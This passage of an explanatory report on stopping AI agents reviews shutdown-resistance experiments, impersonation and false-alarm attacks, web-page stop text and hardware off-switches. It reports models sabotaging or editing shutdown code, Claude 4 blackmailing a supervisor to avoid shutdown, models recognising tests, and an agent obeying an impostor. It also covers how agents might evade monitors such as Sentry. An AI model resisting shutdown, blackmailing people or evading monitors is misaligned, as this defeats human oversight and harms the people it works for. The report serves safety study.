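Experiments can partly answer whether a language model would try to defeat an interrupt. Cullen and colleagues used written questions, but other researchers have given models control of a computer or a robot, announced a shutdown and recorded what the models did. In some of these tests, a model interfered with the shutdown in most trials, but changing the instructions often made it comply. Researchers have also found the opposite failure, in which an agent stops for a stranger or a false alarm.

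### Maths problems and a shutdown script

The best-known test comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A model works through a list of maths problems at a command line, running a short command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warns that requesting the next problem will run a script that shuts the model down before it can finish the list. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model went on to answer later problems, which meant it had got around the script.

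Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade ran this test on thirteen models, and Thorstad summarises their results. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. The researchers then added an instruction to the user's message to comply with a shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of trials when told to comply even if the shutdown interfered with the task. Its rate dropped to 2 percent only when it was told that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

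All three models date from 2025, so these rates don't describe the agents that companies run in late 2026. But even the lowest rates could matter. If a company stopped 500 agents a day and each had a 2 percent chance of resisting, about ten would resist each day.

### Why the script was not an external interrupt

Like an external interrupt, the script would have ended the session whatever the model was reasoning about, but it was an ordinary file on the computer that the model was operating. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a close copy of the test from 2025 and reports that in some runs a model read the script or tried to alter it. The model also controlled the trigger, since the script ran only when the model asked for another problem. A factory would be in the same position if its main controller could rewrite the safety relay's program and had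 to trigger the emergency stop itself.

The test therefore measures what a model does when it can avoid a shutdown, not whether it could prevent one triggered by a mechanism it can't access. If someone had ended the session from another machine, Grok 4's tendency to resist would have made no difference.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, Palisade Research later tested a physical shutdown button. A language model controlled a robot dog, saw through its camera and had the task of patrolling a room that contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". Pressing the button would shut the robot down at its next action. When the model saw a person press it, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the code that handled it. This happened in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten trials are too few to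 conclude that the real robot resisted less often, because its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance rarer in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

The button was physical, but it worked through software that the model could change, and the model had time to act between the press and the shutdown. If the dog's button had opened a switch in the battery cable instead, the model could not have prevented the shutdown, even if it had seen the person press the button.

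### What clearer instructions changed

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who carried out the Google DeepMind investigation, thought the models might simply be unsure what the user wanted. The user had asked for answers to all the problems, and shutting down would make that impossible. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran 1,000 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro for each of several versions of the test.

| Version of the test | Gemini complied immediately |
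|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown in the user's instructions | 7% |
| Instructions say a shutdown message may appear and the model must comply | 84% |
| Instructions say shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and explain how to comply | 100% |
| As above, but the model will also be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

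Google DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to save the answers or submit them early. Gemini therefore did not necessarily sabotage the script in the 93 percent of trials counted as non-compliant in the first row. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

Gemini's written reasoning fits the explanation. Whenever it failed to comply in the second version, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least avoid losing its progress. Some failures were misguided attempts to comply, in which the model output no command at all because it took this to be the way to accept a shutdown, so the third version also told it to keep asking for problems.

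The clearer wording also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempts to avoid shutdown in 500 trials. Samples of this size can still miss rare failures. A model that resisted in 0.3 percent of cases would have about a 5 percent chance of never resisting in 1,000 trials. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their instructions would work in other settings, and they didn't test GPT-5 or Grok 4, the model that had resisted shutdown most.

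They also tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their version of the test and confirmed that these worked less well than their own instructions. They see this as further evidence that the test mostly measures sensitivity to wording. That sensitivity is also a practical problem, because a user who writes one instruction for one agent can't run a thousand trials to find out whether the wording works.

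Another difficulty is that Gemini's reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was a trick and part of the real challenge. This happened in a third of the non-compliant trials in the first version and in 89 percent of those in the second, where there were fewer. A model that treats the shutdown as part of a puzzle may behave differently when the shutdown is real, and it is hard to predict whether it would comply more or less often.

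The problem persists in newer models. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025, since revised) mentions 2026 audits of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which found signs that the model recognised shutdown scenarios as tests without putting this into words. Reading a model's written reasoning, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did, would not reveal this.

### Finishing the task or surviving

The two teams agree more than their exchange of results suggests. In an online discussion, one of the Palisade researchers wrote that the models seem to resist largely to complete their task, and that the team had never claimed they had a general wish to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's fourth version is good evidence that Gemini lacks a strong drive to preserve itself. If it had one, being told it would be wiped and replaced should have made it resist at least occasionally.

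They conclude that the test points to a risk of accidents, where unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. A reader of their post replied that instrumental convergence predicts this result, and that explicit instructions merely outweighed the model's reasoning about staying on in this one case. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful step that might help an agent succeed, and the reader expected such reasoning to grow stronger as models are trained on longer tasks.

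One of the investigators answered that a model might block a shutdown because it would keep the model from completing a particular task, or because training had given the model a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought the first reason was enough to explain the results but didn't rule out the second. The reader didn't accept the distinction, because a model that resists shutdown for the first reason on enough tasks will end up resisting it in general.

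Even the first kind is a problem for a person trying to stop an agent. The models always complied when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers, but people mostly need an emergency stop while an agent is still working, as Summer Yue did.

The explanation suggests stating in every agent's instructions that shutdown comes before the task. This precaution is easy and worth taking, but the agent program could lose the instruction when it condenses a long conversation, as happened with Yue's order to wait.

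### How far the maths test supports the larger worry

Thorstad doesn't dispute that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future ones probably will unless developers intervene. He questions the next step, which is that agents will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons for caution:

1. The task involved no catastrophe, or any significant harm at all.
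2. The evidence comes from a single study of a single task.
3. The problem lies largely with Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. Most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.
4. Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated the behaviour by clarifying the instructions.

The first reason seems the strongest. A model that avoids shutdown to finish some sums has not had to weigh them against anything important, so its choice is weak evidence of what it would do if people were in danger. Palisade's robot trials have weakened the second reason somewhat, although they come from the same organisation and were only a demonstration.

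The third reason depends on the condition, because Grok 4 stands out only when the user has told the models to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in roughly nine out of ten trials. The fourth reason doesn't cover Grok 4, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't test, but Schlatter's strongest wording reduced Grok 4's resistance rate to 2 percent.

Perez recounts a later case of real harm, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July 2026. But the test was of hacking ability, so it doesn't fill the gap that Thorstad identifies.

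### Blackmail and other responses to replacement

In one experiment with Claude 4, as Thorstad describes it, the model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic reported the experiment in 2025 in the system card released with the model, and Aengus Lynch and colleagues wrote about it the same year.

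Separate hardware doesn't stop an agent from pressuring the person who would use the switch, so a working power cut-off can go unused. A company could reduce the risk by authorising several people to stop the agent, so that a threat against one of them isn't enough, and by limiting the agent's access to private information about them.

It is unclear how often an agent would do this outside such a scenario. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) criticise this line of work for relying on a few hand-written scenarios. They had language models generate a large collection of scenarios, called IMPRESS, in which nobody asks for anything harmful and the agent always has a harmless way to deal with the situation. They tested 21 agents and had another model judge whether each agent took the harmful action that the scenario made possible.

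In the scenarios built around a threat of shutdown or restriction, the agents took a harmful action 15.8 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent overall and 26.0 percent in scenarios that tempted the agent to take a shortcut. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers have paid particular attention to shutdown in safety training.

The 15.8 percent, however, counts any harmful action of the kind the scenario was designed to elicit, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data, so it is not a rate of shutdown resistance. For example, if an agent facing replacement hid an error in a report, that would count even if it did nothing to delay the replacement. Across all the scenarios, blackmail was the rarest kind of harmful action, at 0.3 percent. That doesn't contradict the Claude experiment, where the emails contained both a threat to the model and a secret it could use against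 the supervisor.

Chen and colleagues also tested two common safeguards on GPT-4.1 in 400 scenarios. Without a safeguard, the model took a harmful action in 80 of them, or 20 percent. One safeguard, a general instruction to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour, lowered the rate to 17 percent. It prevented harmful actions in about 8 percent of all scenarios but led to new ones in about 5 percent, so it can also make an agent's behaviour worse.

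The second safeguard was Llama Guard, a model that classifies the output of other models as safe or unsafe. It flagged only six of the 400 runs. An external interrupt that relied on this detector, even if it worked every time, would have stopped only one of the 80 harmful runs, along with five harmless ones.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned to argue for their own survival. In the training examples, a model facing shutdown points to the working relationships and unfinished work that would be lost. In 36 new scenarios, the model whose training examples gave the most explicit first-person reasons argued most strongly for its survival. In one conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model openly argued to stay on but neither refused nor deceived anyone. Such a model might still accept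 a shutdown, but its arguments could make people hesitate to shut it down.

### An agent that accepts a stranger's order

An agent that readily obeys a stop order may obey it from anyone. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave twenty researchers two weeks to try to make a group of OpenClaw agents fail. The agents had email accounts, could run commands on their own virtual machines, and talked to people on Discord, a chat service. One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris.

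A researcher who was not Ash's owner changed their display name to "Chris", the owner's name. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user number didn't match and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the impostor as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and instructions. It was also ordered to shut down the system. Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that Ash complied, but in their screenshot caption they write only that it began preparing the shutdown.

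They suggest including the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, but this works only on services that assign such IDs. A more general solution is to require a cryptographic proof of identity. But if an agent accepts stop orders only from its owner, a stranger can't shut it down, and neither can a colleague who sees it deleting the wrong files while the owner is asleep.

One researcher also pressured Ash into withdrawing without impersonating anyone. Ash had published a document naming several researchers, including this one, without their consent, and the researcher rejected every remedy it offered as insufficient. After deleting the names from its memory files, Ash agreed to leave the server and stopped helping other users. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again each time someone new addressed it, because it could not mute the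 channel or halt its own program. When Chris told it to stay, it agreed at once.

An agent can be willing to stop but unable to. Ash could only say that it had stopped, while the agent program kept passing it new messages. An agent that is supposed to shut down on request needs a working shutdown command, and someone should check that the command took effect.

In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a constitution stored in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added invented holidays with rules for behavior. The "security test day" holiday led Ash to try to shut down other agents. A stop order can thus spread from one compromised agent to others that have never spoken to the attacker.

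### False alarms and robots

Robots that take spoken commands face a similar problem, because a microphone picks up everyone in the room. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which someone hides a cheap Bluetooth speaker behind a warehouse shelf. The speaker announces that a motor is overheating, software transcribes the words, and the language model halts the robot. The attacker doesn't have to break into any system, and the model responds to the warning as it should.

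Steinberg and Gal tested four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, on decisions that a household robot might face. Each model received an image of a room, a task and a transcript of what the microphone had picked up. Averaged over all models and settings, "robot must stop immediately" halted the robot in 33.9 percent of trials, and the single word "stop" in 10.4 percent. Most descriptions of a hazard halted it in only 1.7 to 4.1 percent. The description of an overheating motor halted it in 10.9 percent, which they attribute to a camera being unable to show whether the claim is true.

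Two different warnings were at least twice as effective as the same warning repeated, because the models treated them as independent evidence of an emergency. This is reasonable when two people really have noticed the same fire, but an attacker can exploit it by playing a second recording. In longer conversations, the success rate was as high as 98.3 percent.

Steinberg and Gal then tried seven sets of instructions for the robot, including one to distrust all audio and one to check warnings against the camera image. Every set that made false alarms less effective also made the robot respond less to real hazards. Sometimes the robot no longer stopped but kept acknowledging the warning or alerting people, so it still got no work done.

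Sending the operator's commands through a separate text channel helped more consistently. False warnings then halted the robot in 2.2 to 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 4.9 to 14.0 percent when the operator's commands came through the audio as well. Steinberg and Gal recommend separating safety monitoring from the model that chooses actions. In practice, a sensor could measure the motor's temperature and cut its power directly. The recording behind the shelf would not affect such a sensor, and a real fault would stop the motor even without a spoken warning.

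The experiments tested single decisions on simulated scenes rather than a moving robot, so the percentages may not carry over to a warehouse. The underlying difficulty probably carries over, because a false warning can use exactly the same words as a true one.

### Stop orders placed in web pages

Someone who needs to stop an agent may not have access to the machine it runs on. For example, a website owner might want to stop a stranger's agent from collecting personal data from the site. Lee and colleagues used a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test whether text on the page could stop such an agent. They call the method an external kill switch because it needs no access to the model or its servers. The method is still an in-band stop, because the agent has to read the text and act on it.

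Lee and colleagues tested several texts meant to stop agents that had been given a harmful task, such as gathering names and phone numbers. The agents encountered the text on the second page they visited. The researchers measured how many halted at once, excluding those that had already refused the task. The most effective text halted 47.1 percent of the agents on average. A search procedure had selected it for making other models conclude that their task was illegitimate. A direct order to stop halted 46.3 percent, and a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws halted 22.6 percent.

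Results varied widely between models. Across all the methods, GPT-5.2 halted 46.2 percent of the time and Gemma 4 only 8.9 percent. When an operator had told the agent in advance to ignore stop messages on web pages, even the best passage worked only 16.4 percent of the time. This is a serious weakness because a person who deliberately uses an agent for harm has good reason to add that instruction.

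The same texts also stopped agents with legitimate tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 78.7 percent of harmless tasks when the pages contained no stop text, 22.0 percent with the selected passage and 0.8 percent with the direct order. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as account settings or bulk downloads. Every agent in the test was certain to encounter the text, but one in actual use might never open the page or might discard that part of it.

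A website's owner can instead block an agent's requests at the web server, if the owner can recognise them. This works regardless of what the agent has read or decided, but only on that site, so the agent can continue its task on others.

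## Off-switches in chips and data centres

Cutting power to the chips that run an agent's model is the most general external interrupt, because the agent can't do anything without the model. An agent that only loses access to one website can try another. Cutting power works best when whoever wants to stop the agent knows which building the chips are in and can get the staff there to act. For chips in unknown places, engineers have proposed off-switches inside the chips themselves.

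### Cutting the power to a building

Michael Vermeer of RAND, a nonpartisan research organisation, told USA Today that a kill switch for a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy". Someone could pull a plug, cut the power or block the internet connection.

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid would not stop an agent running there, because backup supplies keep the computers on. At a typical large site, batteries take over at once and supply power for some minutes while diesel generators start. The generators can then run for as long as they have fuel. To stop the agent, someone has to open the breakers between the batteries and the servers, or press the emergency power-off button that many computer rooms have in case of fire. If those breakers also respond to commands over the building's control network, an agent with access to that network could interfere with them, so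 a breaker that works only by hand is safer.

Cutting the power also stops everything else on the same supply. Suppose an agent runs on 40 servers in a hall of 10,000, and the rest handle hospital records and payrolls. Cutting power to the hall halts the other 9,960 servers too, and some may lose data they were writing. An operator who knows which 40 servers the agent uses would do better to switch off only those, through their management processors. Vermeer points out that a company that shuts down a whole data centre risks legal liability and angry customers. He thinks the people responsible for the switch are unlikely ever to use it unless they are also liable for failing to.

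Redundancy makes a model harder to shut down. Companies run copies of important services at several sites, and when one site stops responding, software automatically sends its work to the others. An agent program that loses its model at one data centre may get its next answer from another. The software reroutes work after a deliberate shutdown just as it does after a fault, so the operator has to disable the rerouting first or cut the power everywhere. If a company runs a model at 20 sites, and the staff at each have an independent 95 percent chance of carrying out an order to cut the power within the hour, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.

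The agent program can also switch to another company's model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that such a program may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and run on several computers at once. He concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop it. That may be true of a program with accounts at many providers, but most agents depend on one or two providers, which can close the accounts.

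Developers can also spread training across sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of proposals for controlling AI through its hardware, cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one run, the computers exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. A regulator who wanted to halt such a run would have no single point of control, although it is unclear whether this method can scale to the largest models.

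Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect distributed training to let many data centres act as one. They therefore recommend that governments track the chips instead of searching for secret data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that tracking becomes harder as more chips go to small owners. It suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep the chips in a few large buildings.

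### Petrie's embedded off-switch

Cutting the power can't stop chips that have been stolen or smuggled to an unknown location. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into every AI accelerator, a chip specialised for running and training AI models. Each block controls a simple function that the rest of the chip needs. It might control some of the circuits that add numbers, or a junction that sends data left or right.

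Each block keeps its own usage allowance, a number that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The allowance rises and falls as follows:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them out, probably through its owner, to an authoriser such as a regulator.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key, a secret number that it keeps in secure storage.
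3. The block checks the signature against the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. A public key is enough to check a signature but not to produce one.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation that the block lets through subtracts one. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls until a new licence arrives.

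The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, all renewed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier licence is about 1 in 10²⁵. An attacker who opens the chip and reads the public key from its wiring still can't sign licences, because signing requires the private key.

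The blocks take up little space. Checking a signature requires about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

The large number of blocks is meant to make physical attacks impractical. An attacker with expensive equipment might alter one circuit, but Petrie expects that they would have to disable most of the blocks, without damaging the logic beside them, to make the chip usable. If each attempt to bypass a block had a 99.9 percent chance of success, about ten of the 10,000 blocks would still work afterwards, and the chance of bypassing all of them would be about 1 in 22,000.

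As with duplicate stop circuits in a factory, the calculation assumes that the failures are independent. A flaw in the signature check would affect every block at once, so Petrie suggests putting several designs on the same chip. In one that uses no cryptography, each block stores 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and a licence must contain the 50 that the nonce selects. After five years of roughly monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and would typically have to guess 25 of the 50 needed for a new licence. That would take up to 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year if the chip allowed one attempt per second.

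### Stopping a chip by withholding approval

Petrie chose this kind of dead man's switch over an "off" signal because a thief could block the signal by keeping the chip in a shielded room with no internet connection. A chip that needs regular licences would stop working there, because no new licences could reach it.

The disadvantage is that chips can keep working until their licence runs out. Suppose each licence covers two days of full use and an owner renews at noon on Monday. At one o'clock the authoriser learns that the chips are running a dangerous agent and decides to sign no more licences. The chips can still work until noon on Wednesday, 47 hours later. Because the allowance counts operations rather than hours, a licence would last twice as long on a chip running at half capacity. By comparison, Summer Yue's agent started clearing her inbox within minutes.

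Shorter licences would reduce the delay, but brief network failures would then cause shutdowns. Petrie suggests licences lasting days, so that an owner who loses the connection to the authoriser has time to restore it, send the data by satellite or carry it on a storage device.

The delay matters less if someone can also cut the power. When the power returns, the chips cannot resume work until the authoriser signs new licences, because every allowance starts at zero. ISO 13850 similarly requires a machine to stay stopped until a person deliberately resets it. But a data centre would also need new licences for all its chips after an ordinary power failure, possibly while its network was still down.

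### A version in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simpler version called offline licensing, which puts the check in the firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. A licence is a small signed file that allows one named chip a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that time the chip's work. The chip counts the cycles and halts when it has used them up, unless it has another valid licence. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under seven days.

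The main attraction of the firmware design is that it could be ready soon. Petrie estimated that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that manufacturers could install it within a year, even on chips already sold. The H100 seems to have the necessary security features, because it starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed and can reject older versions. But the firmware design has fewer barriers against physical tampering. Also, if Nvidia released a version with a security flaw, owners could keep exploiting the flaw on any chip they hadn't yet updated to a later version.

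Licences in this version aren't issued in response to a fresh nonce, so an owner could save them up and keep running for weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests regulators demand proof that the old licences are gone before issuing more.

The chip also has to keep a permanent record of used licences. It could do this by blowing a tiny fuse for each one, but Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If a chip has 100 fuses and should last five years, each licence has to cover about 18 days, and a regulator who wanted to stop the chip might have to wait that long. Chips could instead request authorisation with a random number every time they start, much as in the later design.

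### What exists and what is only proposed

Ansari's survey, published in April 2026, rates 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting AI hardware. These five ratings bear most directly on stopping a chip or finding it:

| Measure | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| A cloud company suspends a customer's account | Currently deployable |
| Inspectors visit a data centre | Currently deployable |
| Software estimates a chip's location from signal delays | Near-term |
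| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires research and development |
| Several parties must sign before a training run can start | Speculative |

"Requires research and development" means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari based the ratings on published work, not tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would take another four years to become widespread. Counting from April 2026, they would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

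One version of offline licensing slows an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel On Demand is a similar commercial product that lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor. It shows that a company can sell chips whose functions depend on a licence, but not that the lock would withstand an attack by a government.

Ansari also thinks 40,000 transistors per block leaves little room for protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Power measurement seems less of a threat to Petrie's main design, because attackers use it mostly to extract secrets and these blocks contain none. Disturbing the voltage could still make a block accept a false signature. If the extra protection made each block five times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up 2.5 percent of the chip. A manufacturer would notice the lost space, but it would hardly rule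 the design out.

### A switch against thieves and states

All these designs guard against people. Petrie mainly considers a secret project with perhaps a billion dollars trying to unlock 10,000 or more chips, and the most ambitious goal is to resist a state that possesses the chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises earlier proposals for focusing on people who shouldn't have the chip and neglecting the threat from the model running on it.

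An agent on a licensed chip would struggle to attack the blocks directly. It can't rewrite a public key that is part of the wiring, and intercepting the licences would only shut down the chip it depends on. This makes the design far more independent of the agent than the shutdown script in Palisade's test, which the model could edit.

The trigger is a greater problem. A block counts operations but cannot detect what they compute, so an agent breaking into a bank uses up the allowance just as a weather-forecasting program does. Someone has to discover the break-in and persuade the authoriser to withhold the next licence. Petrie expected owners to automate most of the licensing work under the firmware design. If the authoriser also approves requests automatically, licences keep arriving until a person intervenes, so the dead man's switch works like an ordinary off-switch with a delay of several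 days.

An agent might also try to deceive the authoriser, for instance by filing an application that falsely describes its work as medical research. Agent programs can run on ordinary processors without security blocks, so halting the AI chips at one company would not stop a program from using another company's model.

Petrie mentions that future licences could permit only particular model weights or approved kinds of work. An authoriser could then withdraw permission for one model without interrupting other work, such as running a hospital's records system. That would require circuits that can identify what a chip is running, which is much harder than counting operations.

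### Stolen keys, faulty blocks and old chips

Anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could sign unlimited licences. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips. Using different keys is especially important because nobody can replace a public key built into the wiring, so a stolen private key would leave its batch permanently unprotected.

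Losing every copy of the key would be just as serious, because the chips would use up their allowances and never run again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each extra copy gives a thief another target.

Having so many blocks makes the chip hard to unlock but also more likely to fail. If every block is essential and each has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming during the chip's life, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks will fail this way, or 10,000 chips in a fleet of a million. Petrie accepts that faulty blocks could prevent legitimate use and replies that manufacturers already know how to test the many other components in a chip, but the blocks would still have to be very reliable.

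Another objection is that the switch would not cover chips already in use. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks, the older chips' share of the total would fall to about half after ten months and less than 4 percent after four years. But an agent that needs only a few chips could still run on the older ones. Firmware updates could cover some of them sooner if their owners installed them.

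Many countries would also object to a foreign authority that could switch off their computers. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to disabling chips remotely, and expects chip-importing countries to resist giving the United States that power. One proposal would require all or most of a group of governments to sign each licence. If all five members of a group had to sign, any one of them could halt the chips by refusing. If any three signatures were enough, three members would have to refuse to halt the chips, and a thief would have to steal three keys to forge a licence.

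### Nvidia's statement against kill switches

In August 2025, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips don't have kill switches and shouldn't have them. The company argues that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and that sound security relies on several layers of protection so that no single weakness can shut a system down. It points out that its chips are also in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars.

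Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia also compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

The Clipper comparison only partly fits Petrie's design. The Clipper Chip gave the government access to private messages, whereas a security block is meant only to halt the chip, and Petrie also aims to prevent anyone from using the blocks to extract data. Buyers would know about the licences, so the switch wouldn't be a secret backdoor either. But the licensing does require data to leave the chip, about 10 kilobytes of nonces by Petrie's estimate. Petrie concedes that this may worry operators who keep their data centres disconnected from outside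 networks for security.

If chips needed a licence to run, whoever issued it could stop a customer who had done nothing wrong. Putting thousands of off-switch blocks on each chip would not prevent this, because they would all depend on the same approval. Requiring several signatories to agree would make a stolen key less dangerous, but a shared failure, such as an attack on the service that distributes licences, could still halt every chip. Leaving the switch out of chips for medical scanners and cars would limit the damage, though hospitals also rely on data centres.

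### Location tracking instead of an off-switch

US legislation has since moved towards tracking chips rather than disabling them. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster described a plan for rules that would track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting (Reuters, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, focuses on tracking. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a draft avoided any suggestion of mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

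The bill has wide support. A House committee voted 42 to 0 for it in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. In early December, lawmakers were still trying to get it into the final version.

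Even tracking has met resistance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the location feature could give attackers a way in. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that prototypes already work on H100 chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

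On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require smaller specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which helps customers confirm the identity and location of their chips for government inspections (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for companies that don't comply.

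Fleet Intelligence is a program on the customer's server. It can't switch a chip off remotely, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. If the program's reports are accurate, officials could use them to find which building holds the chips and cut the power there. But an agent with administrator rights on the server might be able to disable the program or falsify its reports, and a smuggler could remove it.

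## Separate hardware that watches or slows a running agent

An agent could tamper with monitoring software on its own server, so two designs from 2026 put the controls in hardware that the agent's software isn't supposed to reach. Nvidia's Sentry runs on a separate processor and can cut an agent off from its model. Haiyue Ma and colleagues at Princeton University designed circuits that make a chip run AI models more slowly. Both designs are meant to guard against the running agent itself, whereas Petrie's chip licences mainly guard against the people who hold the chip.

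### A second computer on the network path

Nvidia announced Sentry on 28 September 2026, after several incidents in which agents broke out of test environments. Sentry runs on a data processing unit, a small computer with its own processor and memory that sits between a server and its network. Data centres use these units mainly to take over network and storage work from the server's main processor. Because the unit handles the server's network traffic, it can block one connection and leave the others open. The management processor in many servers is also a separate computer, but it mostly switches the server on and off.

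Nvidia (2026) describes an arrangement in which the agent program runs on one processor, called Vera, and its only path to the model passes through a data processing unit called BlueField-4. An agent's request goes through several checks:

1. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the server. OpenShell, Nvidia's open-source control program, creates the sandbox and by default permits the agent nothing.
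2. The only network route out of the sandbox goes through OpenShell's supervisor, which applies the operator's rules. A rule might let the agent read from a service but not write to it.
3. Traffic that leaves the server reaches the data processing unit, where Sentry inspects it in both directions and applies access rules of its own.
4. Sentry also reads the server's memory to check the environment in which the agent is running.
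5. If the agent breaks a rule, Sentry can block the request or cut off the agent's communications.

An agent that found a flaw in the sandbox and gained administrator rights on the server could rewrite OpenShell's rules and falsify the logs. StorageReview points out that an attacker can see and disable security software on the main processor, while a data processing unit keeps working. Sentry could still act as an external interrupt by closing the path to the model, so that the agent program receives no further output.

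The separation is less complete than that of a contactor on a conveyor belt. Sentry is software that has to process whatever the agent sends, so a flaw in it could give the agent a way in. The server must also have no administrative access to the data processing unit. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* points out that the same company supplies the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that watches them. One mistake in Nvidia's software could weaken both.

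### What Sentry can and can't detect

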